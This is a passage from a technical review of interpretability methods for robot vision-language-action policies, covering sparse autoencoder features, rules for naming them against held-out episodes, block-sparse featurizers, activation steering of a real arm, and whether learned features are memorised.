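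For π0.5, Swann and colleagues used two public versions of the model, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID. For LIBERO they used the whole training set. For DROID they sampled 2,000 episodes, including 250 failures, with 567,088 time steps and 1,545 different instructions. OpenVLA's came from only 428 LIBERO-Goal episodes, or 52,042 time steps. (The paper describes these as matching the model's fine-tuning data, but elsewhere gives the checkpoint as one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial. If the second description is right, the dictionary covers tasks that this version of OpenVLA had not trained on.)

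Researchers disagree most about what counts as one activation. Swann and colleagues average all the tokens of a time step into a single vector. They argue that a time step is the natural unit of robot behaviour because it has one observation and one action, and that a single image patch means little alone. They also wanted to save storage, since keeping every token of one layer for the DROID sample would take about 3.5 terabytes. But the input has 768 image tokens and only about 20 text tokens, so anything present at a single token shrinks by a factor of nearly 800 in the average. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a finding by Grant and colleagues that averaging destroys information critical to the action even when the reconstruction looks good.

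Swann and colleagues tried a finer division, with one vector per camera image and one per piece of text. One feature, F225, responded to the nouns in the instruction and never to verbs or images, a distinction that averaging over all tokens would have hidden. But they found the resulting dictionaries harder to interpret overall. The text tokens that most strongly activated the broadest features were often words such as "the" and "and". They suspect that such dictionaries need more data. We can learn little from this experiment about dictionaries trained on individual patches, because each image vector was still an average of 256 patches.

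### Reading a feature from its activity

To name a feature in a language model, a person reads the passages that activate it most. For a robot, the person watches video with the feature's strength plotted underneath. Swann and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its timing consistently matches an event or visual state that a person can identify, both within and across episodes.

Swann and colleagues start their inspection from a random episode. A heatmap shows the 50 to 100 most active features, one per row, lined up with the camera frames. A person looks for short peaks that coincide with something visible, such as a grasp, and for features that stay on throughout. The person then searches the whole dataset for the moments when a candidate feature is strongest and compares the top ten episodes. If the feature marks grasps, each peak should fall on a grasp, ideally with different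 objects and in different scenes. The person then checks further episodes and statistics such as the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The team developed these steps to label features as general or memorised, and left out ambiguous cases.

Three features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone track the stages of an ordinary LIBERO episode. F128 ("pre-grasp alignment") rises as the gripper moves over the object and peaks as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's image. F1129 ("grasp and place") peaks when the gripper takes hold. F1902 ("transport") rises roughly linearly while the arm carries the object to its destination, where F1129 peaks again. In tasks with two objects, F1129 has four peaks. All three features are active at some point in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the scene or object.

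The names are convenient but imprecise. F1902 seems to track distance to the goal as well as carrying. F128 can activate again after the robot puts the object down, if the arm returns to a vertical position above it, so "gripper directly above an object" might describe it better than "pre-grasp alignment".

F158, from the same layer of the DROID version, is closer to the kind of feature that unlabelled discovery is meant to find. It activates at transitions between parts of a task, when the arm reaches a grasping position, gets hold of the object or nears its destination. In an episode with eight bottles to move, it activated 16 times, each time as a bottle entered the wrist camera's view or the target plate became visible during a grasp. Someone designing probes might well have labelled grasping and carrying, but would be less likely to think of a "ready for the next step" label that covers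 several different transitions.

Swann and colleagues checked in two ways whether such features come from the policy. First, they trained several autoencoders on the same LIBERO activations, each from a different random starting point, and found similar patterns in the strongest features in one episode. Second, they trained an autoencoder on a version of SigLIP, the image encoder used in π0.5, that had no robot training. The resulting features were active much more densely and lacked the sharp peaks at grasps and placements. This suggests that the peaks come from robot training rather than the pretrained encoder, although the published comparison shows only one episode.

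### What the hand judgements establish

Hand-picked features can be meaningful even when the rest of the dictionary is not, so Swann and colleagues drew 20 features at random from each of six dictionaries. They judged 95 of the 120 (79%) to be interpretable. The highest count was 18 of 20, in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone on LIBERO, and the lowest was 14 of 20, in both layer 11 on DROID and layer 24 of OpenVLA. Samples this small give little evidence that the dictionaries differ. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97% for 18 of 20, and about 48% to 85% for 14 of 20. None of the six dictionaries came from the action expert.

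The 79% measures how often a person could find a consistent interpretation, which may be fairly easy with robot data. LIBERO episodes are short and go through the same phases in the same order, so almost any smoothly varying signal will peak near some recognisable event. To test this, people could judge features alongside single coordinates or random directions by the same procedure, without knowing which are which. Swann and colleagues report no such comparison and no measure of agreement between judges. Their standard also accepts features tied to one scene, which are the great majority by their own later classification.

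Ahmed and colleagues object more specifically that nobody tests the features' names on episodes outside the inspection. This is slightly too harsh, because Swann and colleagues checked held-out episodes to see whether the pattern recurred before labelling a feature general. But the person checking already had a name in mind, and no fixed rule decided when the name had failed. Looking mainly at the strongest activations also doesn't show what a feature does the rest of the time, and inspection alone cannot establish that the policy uses the feature.

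Swann and colleagues do give one count of the kind that would help. They describe F1381, in the DROID version, as responding to the grasp of a lid, whether metal, glass, paper or plastic. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid". It was also active in 336 other episodes. Their example is an instruction to move a pot and open it, but they don't count how many of the 336 involve a lid. Once active, the feature stayed on for 99% of the episode on average, far longer than a grasp lasts. These figures would fit a feature that responds to the presence of a lid in the scene at least as well as one that responds to grasping it.

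## The case for naming learned features by outside evidence

Someone who names a feature after watching the ten moments when it activates most strongly can't use those moments to test the name, because the name came from them. A larger dictionary makes it more likely that some feature will match a name by chance. If each of 2,000 features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of peaking at grasps by luck, about two will, and a person looking for a grasp feature may well pick one of them.

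Some researchers therefore keep the unsupervised training but compare the resulting features with evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary, such as the robot's path or a simulator's record of which objects are touching. A computer can make this comparison for every feature, so nobody has to pick out promising ones by eye.

### Events in the path of the robot's hand

Jin and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind in May 2026. They trained autoencoders on single-token activations from OpenVLA and from both parts of π0.5, using 50 rollouts of each LIBERO task. They separately identified when events occurred in each rollout, then checked which features changed at those moments.

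1. *Find keyframes.* An existing algorithm, Automatic Waypoint Extraction, picks the fewest points on the hand's path such that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the real path. If the arm goes straight down and then moves sideways, the corner becomes a keyframe. Rollouts had about four keyframes each on the short suites and six or seven on the long tasks.

2. *Group the keyframes into events.* Position alone is not enough, since an arm can grasp and release at nearly the same spot. Jin and colleagues describe each keyframe by its camera images, the hand's position and gripper state, and the fraction of the rollout that has passed, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. They group similar keyframes within each task and drop any group that occurs in fewer than half of the task's rollouts. This left 173 of 230 groups for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5.

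3. *Score every feature.* Around each keyframe, they take the feature's strength over eleven time steps and compare this trace with three templates. A pulse rises to a peak at the keyframe and falls again, a step-up goes from low to high, and a step-down does the reverse.

A trace's score on a template is the dot product of the two, after the template has had its mean subtracted and been scaled to length 1. Negative scores are set to zero. For example, with three time steps instead of eleven, the pulse template becomes (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and the step-up template becomes (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A feature with strengths 0, 2, 2 scores about 0.8 on the pulse and 1.6 on the step-up, so it counts as a step-up. A feature whose strength stays constant scores zero on every template, however strong it is.

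Subtracting the mean matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues ranked features by their average strength near events, the top features were almost the same as when they averaged over the whole task. On the last layer of OpenVLA, the template ranking shared only 5% of its top features with either list. Switching off the template ranking's top features also lowered OpenVLA's success more than switching off those from the other lists.

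The pipeline can't detect events that leave the hand's path unchanged. Jin and colleagues give the examples of an object slipping and the robot switching to a different object. If the bowl slips out of the gripper and the arm keeps moving as before, there is no keyframe, so a feature's response to the slip doesn't count in its favor. Jin and colleagues suggest adding signals from object motion, contact and force. Anyone studying failures would need these signals, since slips are an obvious kind of failure to look for.

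The pipeline also ranks features without naming them. The final score averages over all events in a suite, so a feature that changes a little whenever the arm turns can outrank one that changes sharply but only at grasps. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model write a short phrase for each OpenVLA event, but the phrases describe the events and don't affect the scores. The researchers acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

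### Comparing tasks with and without a concept

Grant and colleagues start from a concept and search for features that match it. Their score is

score = d × freq

where d is the difference between the feature's average strength in tasks that contain the concept and in tasks that don't, divided by the standard deviation (a measure known as Cohen's d), and freq is the share of samples in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature averages 3 in tasks with a bowl and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, and is active in 40% of samples. Its score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. A feature with twice the contrast that is active in only 5% of samples scores 0.1. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on five VLAs and report 79 distinct concepts across them.

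The score needs very little labelling, because a task's description often shows whether it involves a bowl. But it compares whole tasks, and tasks with a bowl also differ from the others in other ways. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its location in the training data vary together in every learned feature. A feature for "hand over the left side of the table" could score well for "bowl" if the bowls are usually on the left. A ranking also always has a top feature, even when no feature represents the concept.

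### A rule that can reject a name

Ahmed and colleagues built MIND (November 2026) to detect and explain failing rollouts. They set minimum standards for a feature's name and test each name twice.

They fixed a list of concepts before examining any activations. *State concepts* describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and *decision concepts* describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". They then trained a dictionary with four times as many features as the layer has coordinates, using single-token activations. For OpenVLA, this is 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at any token.

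A feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Ahmed and colleagues try fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because weak activity tends to occur on many kinds of frame, while strong activity occurs on a few kinds that look alike. For each concept and each fraction they compute two numbers:

precision = firings with the concept true / all firings

recall = firings with the concept true / all activations with the concept true

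A concept qualifies if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05, and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name.

The recall minimum excludes common conditions that just happen to be true usually when a feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on 200 activations, and "gripper closing next" is true for 190 of them and for 1,000 activations in all. Precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and recall is 190/1,000 = 0.19, so the concept qualifies. If "hand near the table" is true for 196 of the same 200 activations but for 10,000 in all, its precision is higher, at 0.98, but its recall is only about 0.02, so it does not qualify.

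They then fix the name and the firing level and repeat the test on held-out episodes. The feature must meet the same minimums and fire in at least five episodes, with no episode supplying more than half the firings. For OpenVLA, they chose names on nine of the ten tasks in each suite, using twelve of the twenty starting arrangements, and tested them on the other eight arrangements and on the tenth task. The held-out episodes are needed because within the original episodes the dictionary and the names came from alternate frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

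The lid feature F1381 shows how much stricter naming by outside evidence is than naming by hand. It was active in 452 episodes, and the instruction mentions a lid in 116 of them. The name "instruction mentions a lid" has a per-episode recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.26, so it would fail.

However, the rule allows low recall. In the worked example, the feature doesn't fire in 81% of cases where the gripper is about to close. The gripper is very probably about to close when the feature fires, but we can infer little from the feature not firing.

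### How many names survive

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to several alternatives. Single coordinates of the activation show whether a dictionary is necessary, random directions show whether almost any direction would pass, and shuffled labels show how often names survive by chance. The table gives the number of distinct concepts with at least one surviving name, except in the OpenVLA row, which gives the number of features. The two LingBot-VLA tasks are simulated, and their dictionary ranges come from two training runs.

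| Policy and test | Dictionary | Single coordinates | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, new arrangements, per suite | 15–31 decision and 13–28 state features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (74 concepts) | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (74 concepts) | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 | 0 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO, per task | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 | not reported |
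| π0.5 on a physical robot, backbone, stove task | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a physical robot, backbone, cup task | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dictionary has more candidates than there are coordinates, so it has more chances to pass. That can't plausibly explain a difference between dozens of names and none on OpenVLA, but it might explain some of the narrower leads. The physical-robot results are small but hard to get by luck because, with only five held-out attempts per task, a feature had to fire in all five.

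The dictionary's lead over single coordinates is smallest for decisions in an action expert, which is close to the output. In the pot task, the dictionary yielded 28 or 29 named decision concepts and single coordinates yielded up to 25, while for states the dictionary yielded 9 or 10 and single coordinates 4. The dictionary did worse in one case on the physical robot, when π0.5's action expert started from pure noise. Single coordinates then yielded four named concepts on each task and the dictionary yielded none.

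Passing the rule means little for some concepts, such as "hand open", that are true at every action token of a time step. More than 3,000 random directions passed for these concepts on each of the physical robot's tasks, probably because a large part of the expert's activation follows the hand command and almost any direction picks it up. Ahmed and colleagues count these concepts separately, and the table leaves them out for the physical robot.

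A similar check tested features named for an object in an image patch. A feature might seem to detect the basket when it only responds to the part of the image where the basket usually is. In π0.5, the basket feature had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 using the patch's position alone.

Most of the dictionary remains unnamed. Even if the highest OpenVLA counts for decisions and states came from the same suite, they would add up to only 59 of 16,384 features, or about 0.4%. Swann and colleagues judged 79% of their sampled features interpretable. The two figures are compatible because a person can invent a description to fit a feature, while this rule is limited to concepts already on the list.

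### Random networks and repeated training

Research on language models gives two reasons to doubt that a feature with a sensible name reveals how a network works. First, a dictionary of features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report that automatic interpretability scores for features do not separate trained language models from ones with random weights, plausibly because the input already has structure and random layers preserve some of it.

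The same thing can happen in a robot policy. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes on an untrained copy of π0.5. In the backbone, the probes separated true from false cases with a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.998 for the trained backbone and 0.5 for guessing. The untrained backbone still receives the images and joint readings, so much of the robot's state is readable before the policy has learned anything. In the untrained action expert, the score was 0.51.

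The naming rule distinguished the trained OpenVLA policy from an untrained copy, in which no feature received a name that held up. This is good evidence that the surviving names depend on what the policy learned. But 84% of the features in the untrained copy's dictionary never became active, so the lack of lasting names may be partly due to dictionary training settings that suited the trained policy but not the untrained one. Ahmed and colleagues report this dictionary test only for OpenVLA, and neither Jin and colleagues nor Swann and colleagues report a test on an untrained policy.

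The other doubt is whether a second training run would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

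Results on whether robot features recur across training runs are mixed. Two OpenVLA dictionaries that Ahmed and colleagues trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features, 73% of them under the same name. Jin and colleagues trained three autoencoders at each of two sites and matched their features by direction. Any two shared zero to two of their five top-ranked features, although their full rankings correlated at about 0.9. When they kept one OpenVLA autoencoder and resampled the rollouts, all five top features usually stayed the same. The instability in the top five therefore comes mostly from training the autoencoder, not from the choice of rollouts.

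The type of autoencoder may explain part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than those trained with a penalty on total feature strength. Jin and colleagues use a variant of TopK, and Ahmed and colleagues use the penalty. The 81 to 83% also can't be compared directly with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found among all features, because it covers only named features, which had already proved consistent across episodes. The higher figure supports relying on the named features, but not treating the whole dictionary as an inventory of the policy.

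### Are the network's own neurons good enough?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether dictionaries are necessary, arguing that people can read a network's own neurons directly. A neuron here is a hidden unit of a feed-forward network, one of the weights fᵢ(x) that multiply the value vectors, not a coordinate of the activation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, was interpretable, and people attributed this to superposition. With later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *LLMs are not already clean,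 part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the essay's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

Work on language models supports parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a complete explanation gets longer even if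 each neuron is clear.

If this carried over to robots, researchers could apply a naming rule to neurons and skip the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues tried this, and in OpenVLA no neuron received a name that survived. For 29 of 30 combinations of concept and layer, the best dictionary feature had higher precision than the best neuron, typically by a factor of three. In π0.5's action expert the totals were close, with 6 to 8 concepts per task for neurons and 7 to 10 for the dictionary. But nearly all the neurons' concepts hold at every action token. Only one concerned a decision about a particular step of the coming movement, compared with six of the dictionary's.

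This is the best direct evidence that dictionaries are worth training for robot policies, but it doesn't refute Cammarata. The rule tests only what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap argue largely from what a neuron adds to the output. Ahmed and colleagues say they counted rising and falling activity separately for coordinates and random directions, but don't say they did so for neurons. A neuron with one clear function also fails the test if that function isn't on the list of concepts. A fairer test would examine the neurons' effects on actions, as Häon and colleagues began to do with value vectors.

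### What is still free of labels

Under Ahmed and colleagues' rule, every name comes from a list that people wrote in advance, and testing a name requires the same labels as a linear probe.

The autoencoder is still trained without labels, so a match between a feature and a label provides evidence that a probe's accuracy does not. A probe adjusts thousands of weights to fit the labels, so it can find a direction for a concept that plays little part in the network's activity. The autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing the activations. If one of them fires almost only when the gripper is about to close, that pattern is prominent enough in the activations to help reconstruct them. Labels still influence the result, since somebody uses them to pick the best match among thousands of features, but this is a much weaker form of fitting, and the held-out test guards against it.

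The rule is worst at finding unexpected features. F158, from the dictionary Swann and colleagues trained on DROID, fires at three kinds of transition between parts of a task. If its firings were split evenly among them, its precision for each would be about a third at most, and the rule would leave it unnamed unless the list of concepts already included something like "ready for the next step". Jin and colleagues' score would probably rank such a feature highly, because it changes at many events and their method needs no such list.

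The two methods could therefore work together. Event scores would pick out features that respond to something in the robot's behaviour. A person would then propose a new concept for one of these features and say how to label it, and the naming rule would test that concept on episodes the person had not seen. Neither group reports trying this.

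## The case for features with more than one dimension

A feature with a single direction suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as a lid. It may work less well for gripper height, joint angles and gripper opening, because a network may arrange their values along a curve. Some researchers therefore keep unsupervised dictionary learning but give each feature several dimensions.

Their method, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced it for vision models in June, in *Structuring Sparsity*, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* applied it to VLAs in October. Aiden Swann, of Goodfire and Stanford, worked on both papers and on the earlier averaged dictionaries. Matthew Kowal, Curt Tigges and Owen Lewis of Goodfire also worked on the robot paper. A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026)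 argued for reading individual neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, so the group has not settled on one unit of analysis.

### How one curve becomes many features

Suppose a policy represents the gripper's height t as a point on a helix:

h(t) = (cos t, sin t, t/10)

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* uses the example of a helix in activation space. A single number specifies a position along the helix, but the curve spans three dimensions. A feature of an ordinary SAE can reproduce only points on one straight line through the origin, so it fits a short stretch of the helix at best. The SAE therefore splits the helix among separate features that each cover one arc, while a single three-dimensional feature can represent the whole curve.

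The error from using one-dimensional features is easy to calculate if we flatten the helix into a circle. Suppose the policy represents a wrist angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), and only one feature can be active at a time, with a positive strength. With four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the reconstruction of a 45° angle misses half the squared length of the activation. With twelve evenly spaced features, the reconstruction still misses up to 7%, depending on the angle. A single two-dimensional feature can reproduce every angle exactly.

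An SAE could also represent the curve with a few features that are always active together and jointly span it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this "capture" and call the division into arcs "tiling". They trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with each curve spread over many partly redundant features. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

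If the same thing happens in a robot policy, a person who inspects one feature might name it "gripper at 10 cm" and miss that it belongs to a representation of height. Steering also becomes harder. If a wrist angle of 60° is represented as (0.5, 0.87), strengthening the 0° feature by 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87). This points to 30° but is 1.7 times as long as any activation on the circle, so later layers have never received such an input. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why editing single features is often ineffective or brittle. They also suggest that different training runs can divide the same curve in different places, which might explain some of the instability that Jin and colleagues found in their top-ranked robot features.

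An SAE that reconstructs activations well must still have preserved their shape, including the curve, but it is hard to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some groups after training by looking at which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, but they call the procedure an unreliable workaround.

The clearest example of splitting in a real network comes from InceptionV1, the image model that Cammarata discusses. Some of its neurons detect curved lines, each within a narrow range of orientations. SAE features fill some of the gaps between those ranges but are just as narrow. Fel and colleagues trained a BSF on the same model and found one feature that stayed active through all 360°. The curve's orientation could be read from that feature's internal coordinates.

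### How a block works

A BSF divides its dictionary into blocks of b directions each, and treats a block as one feature. The reconstruction is still a sum:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

In an ordinary SAE, z₁ is a number and D₁ is a direction. Here z₁ is a list of b numbers, called the block code, and D₁ is a table of b directions. The encoder computes a code for each block, keeps the k codes with the greatest length (norm), and sets the rest to zero.

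Suppose b is 2, k is 1, and two blocks have the codes (0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). Their norms are 0.9 and 0.99, so the encoder keeps the second block. An SAE given the same four numbers would keep the 0.9, because it is the largest single number. The numbers in a block can be negative, because forcing them to be positive would confine the code to one corner of the block's space and cut off most of a circle.

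When b is 1, the norm is the absolute value of a single strength, and the BSF becomes a TopK autoencoder. The robot paper's SAE baselines are autoencoders of this kind, trained on the same data in the same way. The TopK autoencoder of Swann and colleagues differs slightly because it sets negative strengths to zero.

The norm of an active block measures how strongly the feature is present, as a strength does in an SAE, and the position within the block shows which variety of the feature is present. In layer 3 of π0.5, for example, one block responds to containers in both camera images and the instruction, and the words for different containers occupy different regions of the block. A block in layer 7 varies with the gripper's position in space, although the model receives joint angles and would have to compute the position from them. The published plot covers only one episode, in which position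 and elapsed time change together, so the block may be varying with time instead.

The individual axes inside a block have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the code and the directions to match leaves the norm and the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore look at the shape of the whole cloud of codes instead of trying to interpret each coordinate.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the action

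The usual squared reconstruction error penalises errors of the same size equally, even though some change what the robot does and others don't. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* therefore also tests a Fisher-weighted BSF, named after the Fisher information matrix.

Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's action with respect to the activation, which measures how sensitive the action is to each coordinate. A small reconstruction error e changes the log-probability by about e · g. Squaring this and averaging over many recorded moments gives eFeᵀ, where F, the Fisher matrix, is the average of gᵀg. Training then minimises

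e(F/λ + 0.25 I)eᵀ

Here λ is the average eigenvalue of F, which sets the scale, and I is the identity matrix. The 0.25 I term keeps a fifth of the total weight on ordinary squared error. Without it, the dictionary could leave out any direction with no measured effect on the action.

For example, if an activation has two coordinates and the gradient is always (2, 0), F has a 4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and λ is 2. The penalty for an error e = (e₁, e₂) is then 2.25e₁² + 0.25e₂², so an error in the first coordinate adds nine times as much to the penalty as an equal error in the second.

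The researchers used 2,000 DROID episodes to compute about 28 million such gradients per layer for MolmoAct2, an open VLA. F is a single average for the layer, so a direction that affects the action only at rare moments, such as during a slip, gets little weight.

### Comparing blocks with single directions

To make the SAE baseline strong, the researchers kept every image, text and state token separate and trained on about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. Swann and colleagues had roughly a hundredth as many activations after averaging. In most comparisons, the BSF had 21 active three-dimensional blocks and the SAE had 63 active features, so both used 63 numbers per activation.

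On MolmoAct2, larger blocks reconstructed held-out activations better and changed the probability of the recorded actions less. The number of active blocks was fixed, though, so larger blocks also used more numbers to represent each activation. Fisher weighting made reconstruction worse by the ordinary measure but preserved the action probabilities better.

The researchers trained linear probes on one feature at a time to predict ten quantities, including the gripper's position, its opening and the progress of the episode. They scored each quantity by the best feature's R² on held-out episodes. Blocks scored higher than SAE features, especially in the middle and later layers. Removing a block also moved the gripper's predicted position further than removing an SAE feature did.

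The steering tests used scenes with two objects at opposite ends of a table, such as a banana and an apple. When MolmoAct2 was told to pick up the banana, the researchers edited its activations to make its first chunk of actions reach for the apple. They knew that copying in the complete activations from a run aimed at the apple would redirect the arm, and they looked for a small set of features that would do the same. A search added features until the edit had at least 75% of the effect of the full copy, then removed any that weren't needed.

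Recovery is the share of the full copy's effect that the edit reproduces. If the full copy moves the end of the predicted path 10 cm to the left, and the edit moves it 8 cm left and 3 cm forward, recovery is 80%, because the measure ignores movement at right angles to the intended change. The table gives the average recovery and number of features over 52 held-out comparisons, except that the Fisher-weighted figures for the noun cover only the 50 in which the search succeeded.

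| Edited activations | Blocks | Fisher-weighted blocks | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 83.8% with 2.15 | 78.9% with 2.56 | 81.9% with 3.50 |
| 63 image patches, layer 7 | 84.6% with 20.40 | 88.3% with 16.33 | 97.3% with 36.25 |
| Token from which the model reads out the action, layer 23 | 99.7% with 1.00 | 83.9% with 1.08 | 98.2% with 1.00 |

The SAE did clearly better on the image patches, recovering more of the effect with a smaller edit. It needed more features, but each block has three directions, so the block edit could change about 61 directions and the SAE edit only 36. The gap for the noun is too small to mean much, since the search stops soon after reaching 75% recovery rather than maximizing recovery. Fisher weighting did worst at two of the three sites, so preserving the action probabilities better did not reliably make features better for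 steering.

The result at layer 23 fits poorly with the argument from continuous quantities. The edit there changes the arm's target position in space, yet a single SAE direction worked almost as well as a block. The test may be too easy to show a difference, because it adds the same vector every time and never moves an activation along a curve.

### Redirecting a real arm

The researchers also ran the noun edit in closed loop on a physical robot. They told the robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and applied the edit throughout the rollout to steer the arm toward a different object. They tested three pairs of objects with ten trials in each direction, for a total of 60 trials per method.

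With blocks, the arm reached for the intended object in all 60 trials, grasped it in 58 and completed the task in 56 (93.3%). With SAE features, it reached for the intended object in 53 trials, grasped it in 50 and completed the task in 45 (75.0%). The arm completed more trials with blocks in all six combinations of pair and direction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was widest when the instruction named a towel and the edit targeted a computer mouse, where the arm completed eight of ten trials with blocks and four of ten with SAE features.

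This is the best evidence that blocks are useful for controlling a robot, but it concerns the identity of an object, which is not a continuous quantity. An operator could get the same redirection by changing one word of the instruction. The researchers have not shown closed-loop edits of image patches or target positions. They say such edits would have to track moving parts of the image and adapt as the robot moves.

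### Geometry or extra capacity

Blocks might do better because they match the shape of the policy's representations, or only because each block contains more numbers. Limiting both methods to 63 active numbers rules out one version of the second explanation, that the BSF does better by having more numbers active in total. An SAE can activate any 63 features in its dictionary, while a BSF must activate them in fixed groups of three, so the BSF is more restricted.

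But the budgets match only for the whole dictionary. In the probe test, a block supplies three numbers and an SAE feature supplies one, and three numbers will usually predict the gripper's position better. Removal comparisons are also uneven, because removing a block takes out three directions instead of one. In the closed-loop trials, the block edits used 2.3 blocks on average, or about seven directions, while the SAE edits used 2.5 directions.

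In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give stronger evidence for geometry, using artificial data. They added up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, and measured how much of each shape's variance a matching feature could reconstruct. BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The SAE still did worse when it could use its best g directions to match one BSF block of size g. However, these data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, and BSFs are built on the assumption that activations have exactly this structure.

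Fel and colleagues counted how many bits each dictionary needs to describe a real activation to a given accuracy, including the bits that specify which blocks or directions are active. Choosing 2 blocks out of 10 takes about 5.5 bits, because there are 45 possible pairs. If each block has three directions, choosing 6 of the 30 directions separately takes about 19 bits. Larger blocks leave a smaller error to describe but need more numbers for each code, so they are not always better. On the image model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested, and the best block size was between two and four.

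The researchers also used stable rank to measure how much of the available space blocks use. Stable rank is the total variation of a block's codes divided by the variation along their strongest direction, so codes on a straight line score 1 and codes that vary equally in three directions score 3. In DINOv3, the average levelled off near 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In MolmoAct2, it reached about 5.3 out of 16. Blocks that filled all the available space would score higher.

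A score above 1 doesn't prove that a block represents one concept, though, because a block can also merge concepts that tend to occur together. In layer 13 of MolmoAct2, one block's codes form an X that reflects how far the gripper is open and which side of it an image patch shows. The SAE has one feature for each side. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* presents the block as joining two views of one gripper, but "left side" and "right side" are also good as separate features.

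A fairer test on the robot would let the SAE edit use seven features, or compare each block with the best three SAE features for the same quantity. If blocks still did better, the extra numbers could not explain the difference. Fel and colleagues conclude that BSFs are "not uniformly superior" and that training on separate tokens at a larger scale matters alongside geometry. They also expect robot policies to need their own variant, because the policies' activations follow a path through time and a BSF treats each activation separately.

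## Are the features general or memorised?

Features such as F1129, which marks grasps and placements in almost every LIBERO episode, are rare. Swann and colleagues automatically sorted all the backbone and OpenVLA features in their dictionaries and classified 89% to nearly 100% as memorised, meaning that the features respond to one episode or a few similar scenes. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning on a small robot dataset can teach a policy to replay particular demonstrations. If they are right, this helps explain why policies with high success rates fail when an object moves a few centimetres. But the result could instead come from how they built or sorted the dictionaries, in which case it would be weak evidence about the policy.

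### Four statistics and a classifier

Thousands of features are too many to inspect by eye, so Swann and colleagues compute four numbers for each one from the recorded episodes. An episode counts as active for a feature if the feature's strength is above zero at any point in it.

- *Episode coverage* (c) is the share of all episodes that are active.
- *Mean onset count* (o) is how often the feature switches on in an active episode, on average. It switches on when its strength passes 0.1 and off only when its strength returns to zero, so small flickers don't count.
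- *Mean peak strength* (a) is the feature's highest strength in each active episode, averaged over those episodes.
- *Relative run length* (r) is how long the feature stays on after each onset, as a share of the episode.

Suppose an episode has 160 time steps and a feature is on for eight steps at the grasp and eight at the placement. The feature has two onsets and a relative run length of 8/160 = 0.05. A feature that responds to the look of the table might stay on throughout, with one onset and a relative run length of 1.

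For each dataset, they then labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised by hand, all from one layer, and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO it is

s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

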